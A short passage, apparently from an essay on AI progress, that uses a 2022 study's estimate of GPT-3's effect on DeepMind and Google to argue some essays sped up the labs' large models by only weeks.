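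The 2022 study suggests how large that influence could have been. If GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google by six months in total, those six months include the effects of inside knowledge, the paper, the demonstrations, the press and the commentary. If the essays accounted for a tenth of that, which seems generous, they brought the labs' large models forward by about two and a half weeks. Even at the top of the study's range, a tenth would be less than two months.
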